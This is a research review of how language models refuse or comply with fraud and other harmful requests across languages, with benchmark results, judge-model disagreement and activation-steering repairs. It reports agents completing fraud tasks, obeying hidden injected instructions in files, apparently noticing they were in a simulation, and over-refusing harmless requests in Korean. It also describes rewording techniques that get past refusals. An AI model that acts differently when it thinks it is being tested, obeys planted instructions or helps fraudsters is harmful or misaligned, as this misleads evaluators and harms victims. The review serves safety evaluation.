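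Vij and colleagues mainly measured the share of answers that were acceptable, meaning relevant and of no help in causing harm. This is not a refusal rate, because some prompts were harmless and safe, useful answers also counted. Of the two unnamed models, one averaged 85.1% and the other 73.7%, and in every language both came within about 10 to 15% of their English result. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages lagged slightly behind those in English, both in well-documented languages such as Mandarin and Japanese and in Kiswahili.

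How far other languages lagged behind English depended on the type of harm. In most languages, protection was strongest against intellectual-property violations. It was weakest against attempts to override instructions, where at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, English scored below the best other language, by about 8% for one model and about 14% for the other. Fraud had no category of its own, and the nearest one, non-violent crime, also included crimes such as tax evasion.

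Canada's institute examined the Cantonese answers and found that answers acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse. These differences arose mostly because the model had answered differently in the two languages, not because the reviewer had been inconsistent. Two languages that differed in this way would have the same average, but a persistent user would still be more likely to get an unacceptable answer by trying both. The same effect, on a larger scale, produced the 79% figure.

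### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Researchers can rarely afford to have people read tens of thousands of answers in ten languages, so they use judge models. The joint test checked how well that works. In each language, human annotators reviewed the answers that a judge model had already graded, and Vij and colleagues counted how often the two disagreed:

| Language | Disagreement between judge model and people |
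|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |

Disagreement between the judge and the human annotators in Japanese was at least as large as the language gap the institutes were trying to measure. The amount of training text does not fully explain the disagreement, since there was less in Kiswahili than in French. The judge's errors may well lean toward passing harmful answers. Most often, the model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer, apparently because of the warning. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair that belonged to a named man. The model explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer, which the judge accepted and the human annotator did not.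 If a judge misses such answers more often in Japanese than in English, the model will appear safer in Japanese than it is.

Politeness also makes refusals harder to count. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a flat no, which would be impolite, and in Cantonese they sometimes changed the subject to something lawful or told the user not to proceed. A search for set phrases of refusal would miss these responses. Human review also has weaknesses, because most languages had few reviewers and the published results come from a single run.

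The other studies differ in how far their grading can be trusted. Atil and colleagues had native speakers label 100 answers per language in nine of their ten languages, but found no one to check the Swahili. Agreement was reasonable in all nine, though lower in Bengali, Arabic and Turkish than in English. RefusEU's rates come from two guard models, with GPT-4o mini used to break ties. Kanepajs and colleagues compared two judge models with each other but not with human raters. Small differences between languages in these studies could therefore come from the judge, but a jump from under 1% to 35% is much harder to explain that way.

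### When translation alone no longer works

Zulu gave the highest single-language rate in 2023, so Marx and Dunaiski's 2026 results for the same language, which they call isiZulu, are a useful comparison. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Afrikaans. To reduce the effect of bad translations, they translated 314 harmful requests into these languages and back into English, then kept only the 47 that best matched the originals.

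In response to single requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Across all models, language affected how often answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on how often they were harmful was not statistically significant ($p = 0.089$). Longer conversations drew harmful answers far more often than single requests did.

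This is good evidence that most of these models no longer had the large gap seen in 2023, but weaker evidence that no gap remained. With 47 requests, a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points, so a difference of five or ten points could easily go undetected. English also had the lowest harmful rate in all seven models, as would be expected if a small gap remained. The requests may also not be typical of what people ask, because they survive machine translation unusually well.

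The models were also all commercial. Together with the HarmBench results, this suggests that the remaining gap is larger in open-weight models than in the big commercial chatbots. The results for DeepSeek-V3, which is also open-weight, are consistent with this.

### Korean and the direction of the gap

Lee and colleagues built the most careful comparison of a single pair of languages, English and Korean. Their test has 1,235 tasks on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and organised crime, which expert translators put into Korean. For 565 tasks the country did not matter, so each had one English and one Korean version. The other 670 named particular agencies, people or sites, so each had four versions, combining English or Korean wording with an American or Korean setting. This separates the effect of the language from that of the country.

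Instead of a simple yes or no, they scored how much harmful content an answer contained. Each task has a checklist of up to seven harmful items, with weights from 1 to 3 for seriousness. An answer's score is

$$r = 100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. A refusal scores 0. If a checklist has three items weighted 3, 2 and 1, an answer that supplies only the first scores 50.

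Scores on the 565 tasks averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English across 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Mistral Large 3's score fell by 28 points, while the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 did not fall. Moving a task from an American to a Korean setting lowered scores by about another 4 points. When the tasks were worded in English, this change of setting lowered the scores of all 14 models.

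More frequent refusals only partly explain why the models' answers were less harmful in Korean. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, answers from 12 of the 14 models were still significantly less harmful. The models may have answered more cautiously, or their help may have been less competent.

The wording of the requests strongly affected the results. Specialists had refined the original requests in English until they worked against American models, and a trick that depends on the tone of an English sentence may not work in Korean. Lee and colleagues therefore had every task reduced to a plain request of one or two sentences. Models then complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points. This small average difference combines larger ones in opposite directions. The five proprietary models from American developers complied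 less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models complied more often, by 6.0. Among models from Korean developers, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean, while K-EXAONE and Solar Open showed almost no difference.

Atil and colleagues' results for Korean look similar. With plain requests, all four open-weight models gave more unsafe answers in Korean than in English, GPT-4o gave about as many, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer. When the team reworded the requests using two published techniques for getting round refusals, three of the four open-weight models gave fewer unsafe answers in Korean than in English under both techniques. Two teams using different requests and models thus found that adversarial wording can reverse the gap.

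No single ranking of languages holds for every model and every style of request. When requests were reworded using one of those techniques, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 82% of them in Bengali and 15% in English, so rewording can also create a large difference between languages that barely differed before. In the joint test, Korean was one of the languages in which attempts to override instructions worked best.

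Some models also refused harmless requests in Korean up to about twice as often as in English. The apparently better protection in Korean is therefore partly a greater tendency to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### What developers publish

Independent tests tend to lag behind model releases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, among the newest models in the comparisons above, already have successors. Developers test their models earlier and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

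*Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, so it did not achieve this by refusing everything.

However, none of the seven is a low-resource language, and results can depend heavily on which languages are tested. Between 12.5% and 13.5% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers to HarmBench were unsafe in English, Arabic and Chinese, but 49.5% were unsafe in Telugu. Overall scores can also hide weaknesses on particular subjects. Claude Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances.

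Anthropic's (2026) short online Transparency Hub summaries for two of its more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, break results down by subject and setting, not by language. For instance, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and refused 84.3% of harmful requests when working as a coding agent. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page compares ability across languages, not refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in Swahili, so weak language ability would offer little protection against misuse in Swahili.

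## How models respond to fraud requests in different languages

Few researchers have tested fraud separately from other harms in more than one language. Some counted how often a model refuses to help a fraudster. Others had models write scam emails or play the scammer in a conversation, then checked whether a detector or the other party recognized the scam. This second kind of test starts after the model has agreed to help, so it provides little evidence about refusal.

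### Fraud tasks in nine languages

The fullest results on refusal come from a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and similar government bodies. This is the exercise in which an agent failed a Hindi task because it had translated the names. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute tested two agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. The tests were in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents used simulated tools, which imitated actions such as sending an email but had no effect outside the test.

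Each language had 77 fraud tasks. In 64 of them, the user openly asked for something fraudulent, such as a fake identity or a phishing message. In the other 13, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. Most tasks came from public English test sets, and Kenya's institute wrote ten more about phishing and impersonation. The teams used machine translation, had native speakers check the results, and sometimes changed local details. The Hindi version, for example, replaced the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

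The institutes did not name the agents. Model A was a large closed model. Model B was a smaller open-weight model whose developer listed only three of the nine languages as supported: English, French and Hindi. Human annotators read the whole record of each task, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools, and marked it as a pass or a fail. The main measure was

$$\text{Pass rate} = \frac{\text{tasks that annotators marked as a pass}}{\text{all tasks}} \times 100\%$$

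If the user openly asked for help with fraud, the agent passed only if it refused outright. It failed if it began the task and then got stuck. If the fraud was in a hidden instruction, the agent had to avoid carrying out that instruction without refusing the user's harmless request.

The table combines the fraud results that the national teams reported for each language. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the rates for the two groups of tasks or, for Farsi, from the reported drop compared with English. The Telugu team did not report a separate pass rate for fraud.

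| Language | Open fraud requests refused, Model A | Open fraud requests refused, Model B | Pass rate on all fraud tasks, Model A | Pass rate on all fraud tasks, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56–58% | 44% | ≈52% | ≈40% |
| Japanese | 53% | 33% | ≈48% | ≈30% |
| French | 48% | – | 44% | 45% |
| Kiswahili | 39% | 19% | 49% | 16% |
| Mandarin | 38% | 28% | ≈32% | ≈25% |
| Hindi | – | – | 44% | 27% |
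| Farsi | – | – | ≈35% | ≈25% |
| Korean | – | – | 34% | 22% |

Model A did best in English, and Model B did better in English than in any other language except French. This supports the safety-gap view for these two models, although even in English they agreed to a large share of openly fraudulent requests. The amount of training text does not explain how the languages rank. Mandarin has about as much text available as any language except English, yet Model A refused about as few openly fraudulent requests in Mandarin as in Kiswahili.

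The overall pass rate can mislead because it combines different kinds of task. Model A's 49% in Kiswahili is close to its English rate only because it passed all 13 tasks with hidden instructions, compared with 4 of 13 in English. Those tasks test whether a fraudster can hijack someone else's agent. On the open requests, which are closer to what a fraudster would type, Model A's pass rate was 17 percentage points lower in Kiswahili than in English.

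The test setting may also have affected the results. In English, Model A appeared to detect that it was in a simulation at least twice, and Model B at least five times. Agents sometimes carried out a harmful task while warning against doing it in real life. They might have refused some of these requests if the tools had been more realistic.

### Agents that agreed but could not finish

Partial attempts also count as failures, so a low pass rate in a language does not mean that a fraudster would get more finished work in it. In Telugu, Model A partly carried out the harmful activity in 36% of fraud tasks, compared with 14% in English. For Model B, the figures were 22% and 6%. One common cause was that the agents turned names written in Telugu script back into English, so tools that looked for an exact match could not find them.

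Canada's team found the same pattern in Farsi. When the agents agreed to a harmful task, they often completed it in English but only did part of it in Farsi. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than safer, and expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves, as the safety-gap view would predict.

The difference between languages was clear in some tasks that required little skill with tools. One request from the Kenyan set asked the agent to pose as a mobile-money company's customer service and direct a customer to a fake page for changing their PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. Another request asked the agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer payment codes, and both agents complied in both languages. The agents may have missed the harm in Telugu, but it was detectable, since a small guard model flagged 99% of the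 Telugu fraud requests.

France's team looked for kinds of request that a model would consistently refuse in only one language, English or French, and found none. Given similar requests for manipulative emails, the same model might refuse in English and comply in French, or the reverse, depending on the exact wording.

### What the judge models got wrong

Two other models also graded the agents' work. Judge C was a large closed model, and judge D was a smaller open-weight model whose developer claimed support only for English. Seah and colleagues checked both judges' grades against those of the human annotators.

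On fraud tasks, judge C disagreed with the annotators 9% of the time in Korean, 10% in French and 12% in English, but 27% in Hindi, 30% in Kiswahili and 34% in Mandarin. Judge D did worse in all six languages. The judges made some basic mistakes, such as classing a request as harmless when a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts.

In Japanese, such errors made the gap with English look much larger than it was. According to the human annotators, Model A refused 58% of open fraud requests in English and 53% in Japanese, a difference of about 5 points. Judge C's grades gave rates of 75% and 63%, a difference of 12 points. Model B's refusal rate was also higher in English, by 11 points according to the annotators and 23 according to the judge.

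### How large a gap must be before it means something

With 64 requests per language, luck alone can produce differences of several points. A confidence interval indicates how much. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages from small samples, runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of requests and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In English, Model A refused 36 of the 64 open fraud requests by the lower of the two counts, or 56%. Putting $\hat p = 0.5625$ and $n = 64$ into the formula gives an interval of 44% to 68%. In Kiswahili, it refused 25 of 64, or 39%, with an interval of 28% to 51%.

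The refusal rates may differ even though the two intervals overlap. If the two sets of requests were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference in rates would run from just above zero to about 34 points. Model A probably refused less often in Kiswahili, but how much less is very uncertain. The 5-point difference between English and Japanese could easily be due to chance.

The requests were in fact the same in both languages, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Korea's team counted how often the result changed when a task moved from English to Korean, using both agents and both fraud and leak tasks:

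| | Pass in Korean | Fail in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass in English** | 62 | 50 |
| **Fail in English** | 9 | 118 |

Of the 59 tasks with different results in the two languages, 50 were passes in English and failures in Korean. The split would be roughly even if language made no difference, and this one is far too lopsided to be chance. Inconsistent grading could still account for part of it, and the institutes ran each task only once. The result also contrasts with Lee and colleagues' finding that most models gave less harmful answers in Korean.

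### Smaller tests in Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models using 300 harmful questions on ten subjects, including fraud. GPT-5.1 reworded each question in six persuasive styles, and the results were then translated into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi with Google Translate. With the English versions, this made 9,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

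Averaged over all ten subjects, the attacks mostly worked, and no language was the weakest for every model. The success rate was highest in Bengali for Gemma 3 (4B), at 81.7%, and for Sarvam-M, an Indian model, at 74.6%. It was highest in Marathi for Qwen3 (8B) and in Hindi for Llama 3.1 (8B). Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English, gave harmful answers to 68.3% of prompts in Hindi, but 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that low rates in Punjabi and Marathi may reflect short or incoherent answers rather than better safety. When prompts are worded persuasively, a model may therefore be most dangerous in a language it knows well, as the language-ability view suggests.

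Results for each subject are much less certain than these averages. The 300 questions cover ten subjects, an average of thirty each, and six rewordings of one question are not six independent tests. At a measured success rate of 50%, the Wilson interval for thirty questions runs from 33% to 67%. A 10-point difference between Hindi and Bengali on fraud could easily be due to chance, but a 50-point difference probably would not be.

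Open models often write scam text in English, as they did in *GuardPhish*, so a high success rate for fraud requests in other languages is not enough to show that models refuse less often in those languages.

The refusal test in *Inspect India Evals* covers English and four Indian languages, and all five open-weight models refused every harmful request. But this was a pilot with only five samples per model in each part of the test, and five refusals out of five are compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 57%. The samples also had to cover several kinds of harm, so the result is weak evidence that the models would refuse requests for, say, investment scams in Tamil.

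In the part that includes UPI payment fraud, Gemma 2 (27B) and Sarvam-M (24B) handled all five samples correctly, Qwen 2.5 (32B) three, Llama 3.1 (8B) two and DeepSeek-R1 (14B) one. These samples came from a set that also covers identity documents, lending and disinformation. The set mixes harmful requests with legitimate ones, so a wrong answer could mean that a model helped a fraudster or that it refused an ordinary question about payments.

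### Local fraud and register in Bengali

Translated tests tend to miss frauds that depend on local institutions. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built around crimes in Bangladesh, including fraud on bKash, the country's leading mobile-money service. The test has 879 prompts on 17 subjects. A native speaker wrote 309, and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted 570, which native speakers then checked. Eighteen models responded to every prompt.

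The set's 51 prompts about mobile-money fraud produced 918 answers, of which 56.3% were at least partly harmful and 17.3% were fully harmful. A partly harmful answer names tactics or channels, while a fully harmful one supplies details such as scripts, prices or step-by-step instructions. Models often helped with this fraud, but both percentages combine English and Bengali prompts, so they don't show whether models helped more in Bengali.

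The comparison between languages covers all 17 subjects together. Islam and colleagues wrote the requests in two English styles and three Bengali registers:

| Version of the request | At least partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, plain | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from an institution | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, from an institution | 55.7% | 14.0% |
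| Bengali, chat style | 45.8% | 7.7% |

The style of a request mattered more than its language. Models gave at least partly harmful answers about 17 percentage points more often to newspaper-style Bengali than to chat-style Bengali, and 17 of the 18 models showed some difference in this direction. The plain English and newspaper-style Bengali requests differ in style as well as language, though Islam and colleagues attribute the 13-point difference in harmful answers to language. Models gave fewer harmful answers to chat-style Bengali than to plain English.

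Whether models were safer in Bengali or English also depends on what counts as harmful. If only fully harmful answers count, models were safer in every Bengali register than in either English style. The researchers read 200 of the harmful or partly harmful answers to newspaper-style requests and found that 194 were written as news articles. For example, Gemma 4 (26B) drafted an investigative report about an investment scam on Telegram but refused the chat-style version of the request as cybercrime. An article like this could teach a beginner something about how a scam works, but it isn't a message to send to a victim, so the stricter measure is probably more relevant to a fraudster who wants one.

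Some models' answers changed far more between languages than the average did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave at least partly harmful answers to 14.5% of plain English requests, 70.0% of chat-style Bengali requests and 87.9% of newspaper-style Bengali requests. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 7.5%, 14.7% and 37.9%. Llama 3.3 (70B) gave fewer such answers in Bengali, falling from 51.4% in plain English to 25.3% in chat-style Bengali and 42.5% in newspaper-style Bengali. Style alone does not explain the increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it appears in both Bengali styles.

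Claude Opus 4.7 was also the judge, which is a possible weakness. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same answers and ranked the models almost identically. It found 50.0% of the answers at least partly harmful, compared with Claude's 53.6%. Two native speakers agreed only moderately on whether an answer was unsafe, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The test includes no harmless requests, so it cannot show how often models refuse such requests.

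The researchers also searched twelve English safety datasets, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms tied to crime in Bangladesh and found no instances of "bKash". The researchers do not claim that this caused the harmful answers, but a model trained on such data would have seen few or no examples of refusing to help with this fraud.

### Swahili and Twi

Evidence on fraud itself is very limited for two African languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) studied general harmful requests in Swahili, Twi, Hausa and Amharic. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English test set, then wrote a second version of each request in more natural local wording. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

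The researchers mainly examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes while it reads a request. They averaged these numbers over harmful and harmless English requests and took the difference, $r_{en}$, as the direction associated with refusal. They calculated the same difference, $r_L$, for each African language. The share of the English signal that remains is

$$\text{Retained signal} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_L}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

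A score of 100% means that harmful requests in another language shift the model along the refusal direction as far as English ones do, and a negative score means they shift it the opposite way. For literal translations into Twi, the score was 4% in Mistral 7B, 6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For Swahili, it was 27% in Llama but slightly negative in Mistral and Qwen.

In the one clear fraud example, a user asks in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, and Llama declines. This fits Llama's stronger signal in Swahili, but one example can't establish a refusal rate. It can also be hard to tell compliance from confusion. When asked for help selling stolen goods, Mistral declined in English, but in Swahili it offered to find a buyer and began a list that contained nothing useful. The paper's main text calls this coherent compliance, while the note beside the example says the model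 had only a limited understanding of the request.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to reply with one of a fixed set of refusal phrases. The average was about 1% across the four languages. The models could refuse in other words or produce gibberish, and Qwen often answered Twi requests in French, so this estimate does not imply that they complied 99% of the time.

### Writing convincing Japanese

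In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui tested what happens when refusal is no longer an obstacle. They further trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 real Japanese phishing emails, then generated messages about banks, deliveries, taxes, social insurance and online payments. After removing duplicates and nonsense, they had 5,570 phishing emails and 3,589 legitimate ones.

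The paper reports no refusal rates, but it mentions that the free version of ChatGPT refused a direct request in Japanese for a fake bank email, then answered a reworded one with warnings attached. There was no English version for comparison. The researchers did not ask people whether the emails were convincing. They reviewed the emails themselves and found odd grammar, invented technical terms and stray English words, so small models had not fully overcome the language barrier that once protected Japanese readers.

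The researchers then tested how well six detection models could separate the phishing emails from the legitimate ones. They varied how much of the detectors' training data was in Japanese, with the rest in English. The table gives accuracy on the Japanese emails.

| Detector | No Japanese | 10% Japanese | 50% Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 54.5% | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| Tohoku BERT (Japanese) | 48.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
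| DeBERTa (Japanese) | 42.1% | 88.4% | 94.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 43.5% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 46.6% | 85.5% | 92.7% |
| mT5 small | 44.2% | 76.4% | 75.9% |

All six detectors trained only on English phishing did worse on the Japanese emails than labelling every email as phishing, which would have been right about 61% of the time. Adding a small share of Japanese examples to the training data brought most of the improvement. The paper concludes that detectors built for Japanese worked best, but a multilingual detector had the highest score, by a tenth of a point.

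The high scores may not carry over to real email. The number of phishing emails equals the number written by the two retrained models, and the number of legitimate emails equals the number written by the original models. A detector could therefore have scored well by recognising which version of a model wrote an email, without learning anything about phishing.

### Playing the scammer in Chinese and English

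*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* measures persuasion over conversations of up to ten turns, in which one model plays the scammer and another the potential victim. The conversations cover ten types of fraud taken from Chinese police descriptions, such as fake customer service and fake investments. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, played both roles in 8,960 Chinese and 9,688 English dialogues. Two people checked how each dialogue ended.

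| How the dialogue ended | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The victim recognised the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| No clear result | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The dialogue broke down | ≈28% | ≈21% |

Scams rarely succeeded in either language, and they succeeded slightly less often in Chinese. These rates do not predict how people would respond, because the victim was also a language model, which could be much more or less suspicious than a person.

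The dialogues that broke down offer some indirect evidence about refusal. Most broke down because a model's safety training or rules stopped it, usually within the first few turns. If these breakdowns count as refusals, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what the safety-gap view would predict. However, the researchers had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models for consistently refusing to write scam content on the first turn. The remaining eight models were included because they were willing to write it, so even their combined refusals are weak evidence about models in general.

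### Which models the tests cover

Only two of these studies give a refusal or compliance result for fraud alone, and only the institutes' exercise breaks it down by language.

| Study | What it measures | Models | Fraud results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seah and colleagues | Refusal and safe use of tools | Two, unnamed | By language |
| Islam and colleagues | Harmful answers | 18, open and closed | English and Bengali combined |
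| Mondal and colleagues | Harmful answers to persuasive requests | Five open, up to 24B | One of ten subjects |
| *Inspect India Evals* | Refusal, including over-refusal | Five open, up to 32B | Mixed with other harms |
| Oppong and colleagues | Internal refusal signal | Small open models | Single example |
| Meléndez and colleagues | Writing and detection | Two small open models | Japanese only, no refusal rate |
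| *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* | Persuasion | Eight, open and closed | By language, no refusal rate |

None of the studies covers the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they don't show whether those models refuse to write a fake bank message less often in Telugu than in English. Islam and colleagues came closest, testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.3, but from those three companies they tested only smaller or older models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

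## Why a model may refuse in English and comply in another language

When a model refuses to write a fake bank message in English but writes one in Khmer, there are at least four possible reasons. The model may not have understood the Khmer request. It may have understood the words but not recognized the request as harmful. It may have recognized the harm and complied anyway. Or the translation may have changed the meaning of the request. The refusal rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but each predicts different patterns in the model's answers and internal activity.

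| Explanation | Answers to harmful requests | Activity inside the model | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand | Mostly off-target or garbled; answers to harmless requests suffer too | Little difference between harmful and harmless requests | Better language ability |
| It understands but misses the harm | Usable | Harmful requests resemble harmless ones, especially if the wording is similar | Examples of harm in that language |
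| It registers harm but does not refuse | Usable | Harmful and harmless requests differ clearly | Tying the existing signal to refusal |
| The translation changed the request | Fit the changed wording | Depends on the changed wording | Correcting a limited number of translations |

These explanations can overlap. A model that understands Khmer poorly, for example, may recognize the topic of a request but miss the detail that makes it harmful.

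### Confusion does not produce good scam messages

A model that cannot understand a request for a phishing email is unlikely to write one. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, included harmless requests to check whether the models understood. When requests mixed two languages, compliance with the harmless ones fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-target answers to them rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Confusion alone should also have reduced harmful answers, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. A model can therefore become less competent and more harmful at the same time, although mixed speech is a different problem from written Khmer.

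A small model may also seem to refuse when it is unable to answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 40% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model failed to produce a usable answer or declined because of the language. Among larger models, genuine refusals were the largest group in every language.

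*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested whether Gemini understood the requests it was given. Changing which part of a request appeared in another language shifted Gemini's refusal rate by 5.3 percentage points in both Spanish and Chinese. When the researchers kept only the requests that Gemini could correctly restate, the shift was still 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese, although the Spanish result was no longer statistically significant. Gemini probably knows both languages well, so these results are weak evidence about languages it may know less well, such as Khmer.

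### How researchers read harm from a model's activations

To find out whether a model registers harm, researchers look at its internal activity, or activations. The model computes a new set of these numbers at each of its layers, or processing steps. The usual method has four steps:

1. Give the model many harmful and many harmless requests, and record the activations $h(x)$ for each request $x$ at one layer, normally at the end of the request.
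2. Average the activations within each group, which gives $\mu_H$ for harmful requests and $\mu_N$ for harmless ones.
3. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $v$ that leads from harmless to harmful.
4. Project the activations of a new request onto that direction to get its harmfulness score, $s(x)$.

$$v = \frac{\mu_H-\mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H-\mu_N\rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

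Each layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmful English requests average $(5, 2)$ and harmless ones average $(2, -2)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The harmful average then scores 4.6 and the harmless average scores −0.4, so the midpoint is 2.1. A new request with activations $(4, 1)$ scores $0.6\times4 + 0.8\times1 = 3.2$, which is above the midpoint, so it looks harmful.

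Suppose scores are lower in Khmer, averaging 1.5 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but a cut-off of 2.1 taken from English would miss most of the harmful requests. A model can therefore contain information about harm that is too weak to trigger a refusal.

Researchers often measure separation by AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC does not prove that the model uses the direction, so researchers also add the direction to the activations, or remove it, and see whether refusals change.

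### A harm signal that fails to trigger refusal

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, by Aziz, Hanif and Koto (June 2026), makes the main case that models register harm but fail to act on it. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl. In each language, they used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, machine-translated from English.

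On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven mid-resource languages and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those six languages.

The researchers calculated a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. When they removed it, refusals of harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. It also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, as in the invented Khmer example, and the researchers had to add more of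 the direction before refusals peaked.

Aziz and colleagues then tried to close the gap without retraining the models. They built a small classifier from the harm directions of the high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. The system added the harm direction to the model's activations when the classifier labelled a request harmful, and removed it when the classifier labelled a request harmless.

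For each language, the study's main table gives figures for harmful requests refused, harmless requests refused, and the difference between them. The averages below use the first two figures for the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
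| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| All three | 43.9% | 67.2% | 9.8% | 12.7% |

The repair increased refusals of harmful requests far more than refusals of harmless ones. Qwen had the largest increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 11.6% to 25.6% in Sinhala. AdaSteer, an existing method, performed much worse with the same data. It led to refusals of about 60% of harmful requests but also 53% of harmless ones. The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, the repair reduced the difference between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 points to 19.0.

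The repair also worked on harmful requests that native speakers had written or edited in five Indonesian language varieties, so the result does not depend entirely on machine translation. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama.

Even with the signal adjusted, Qwen still failed to refuse some harmful requests. In 68% of these failures, the classifier had correctly identified the harm and the system had added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful requests even with the adjustment. By contrast, nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

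Models' failure to understand the prompts may also explain more of the study's results than its title suggests. The study instructed its judge model to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. Qwen's lowest refusal rate, 4.4%, was in Amharic, where native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found its script severely corrupted.

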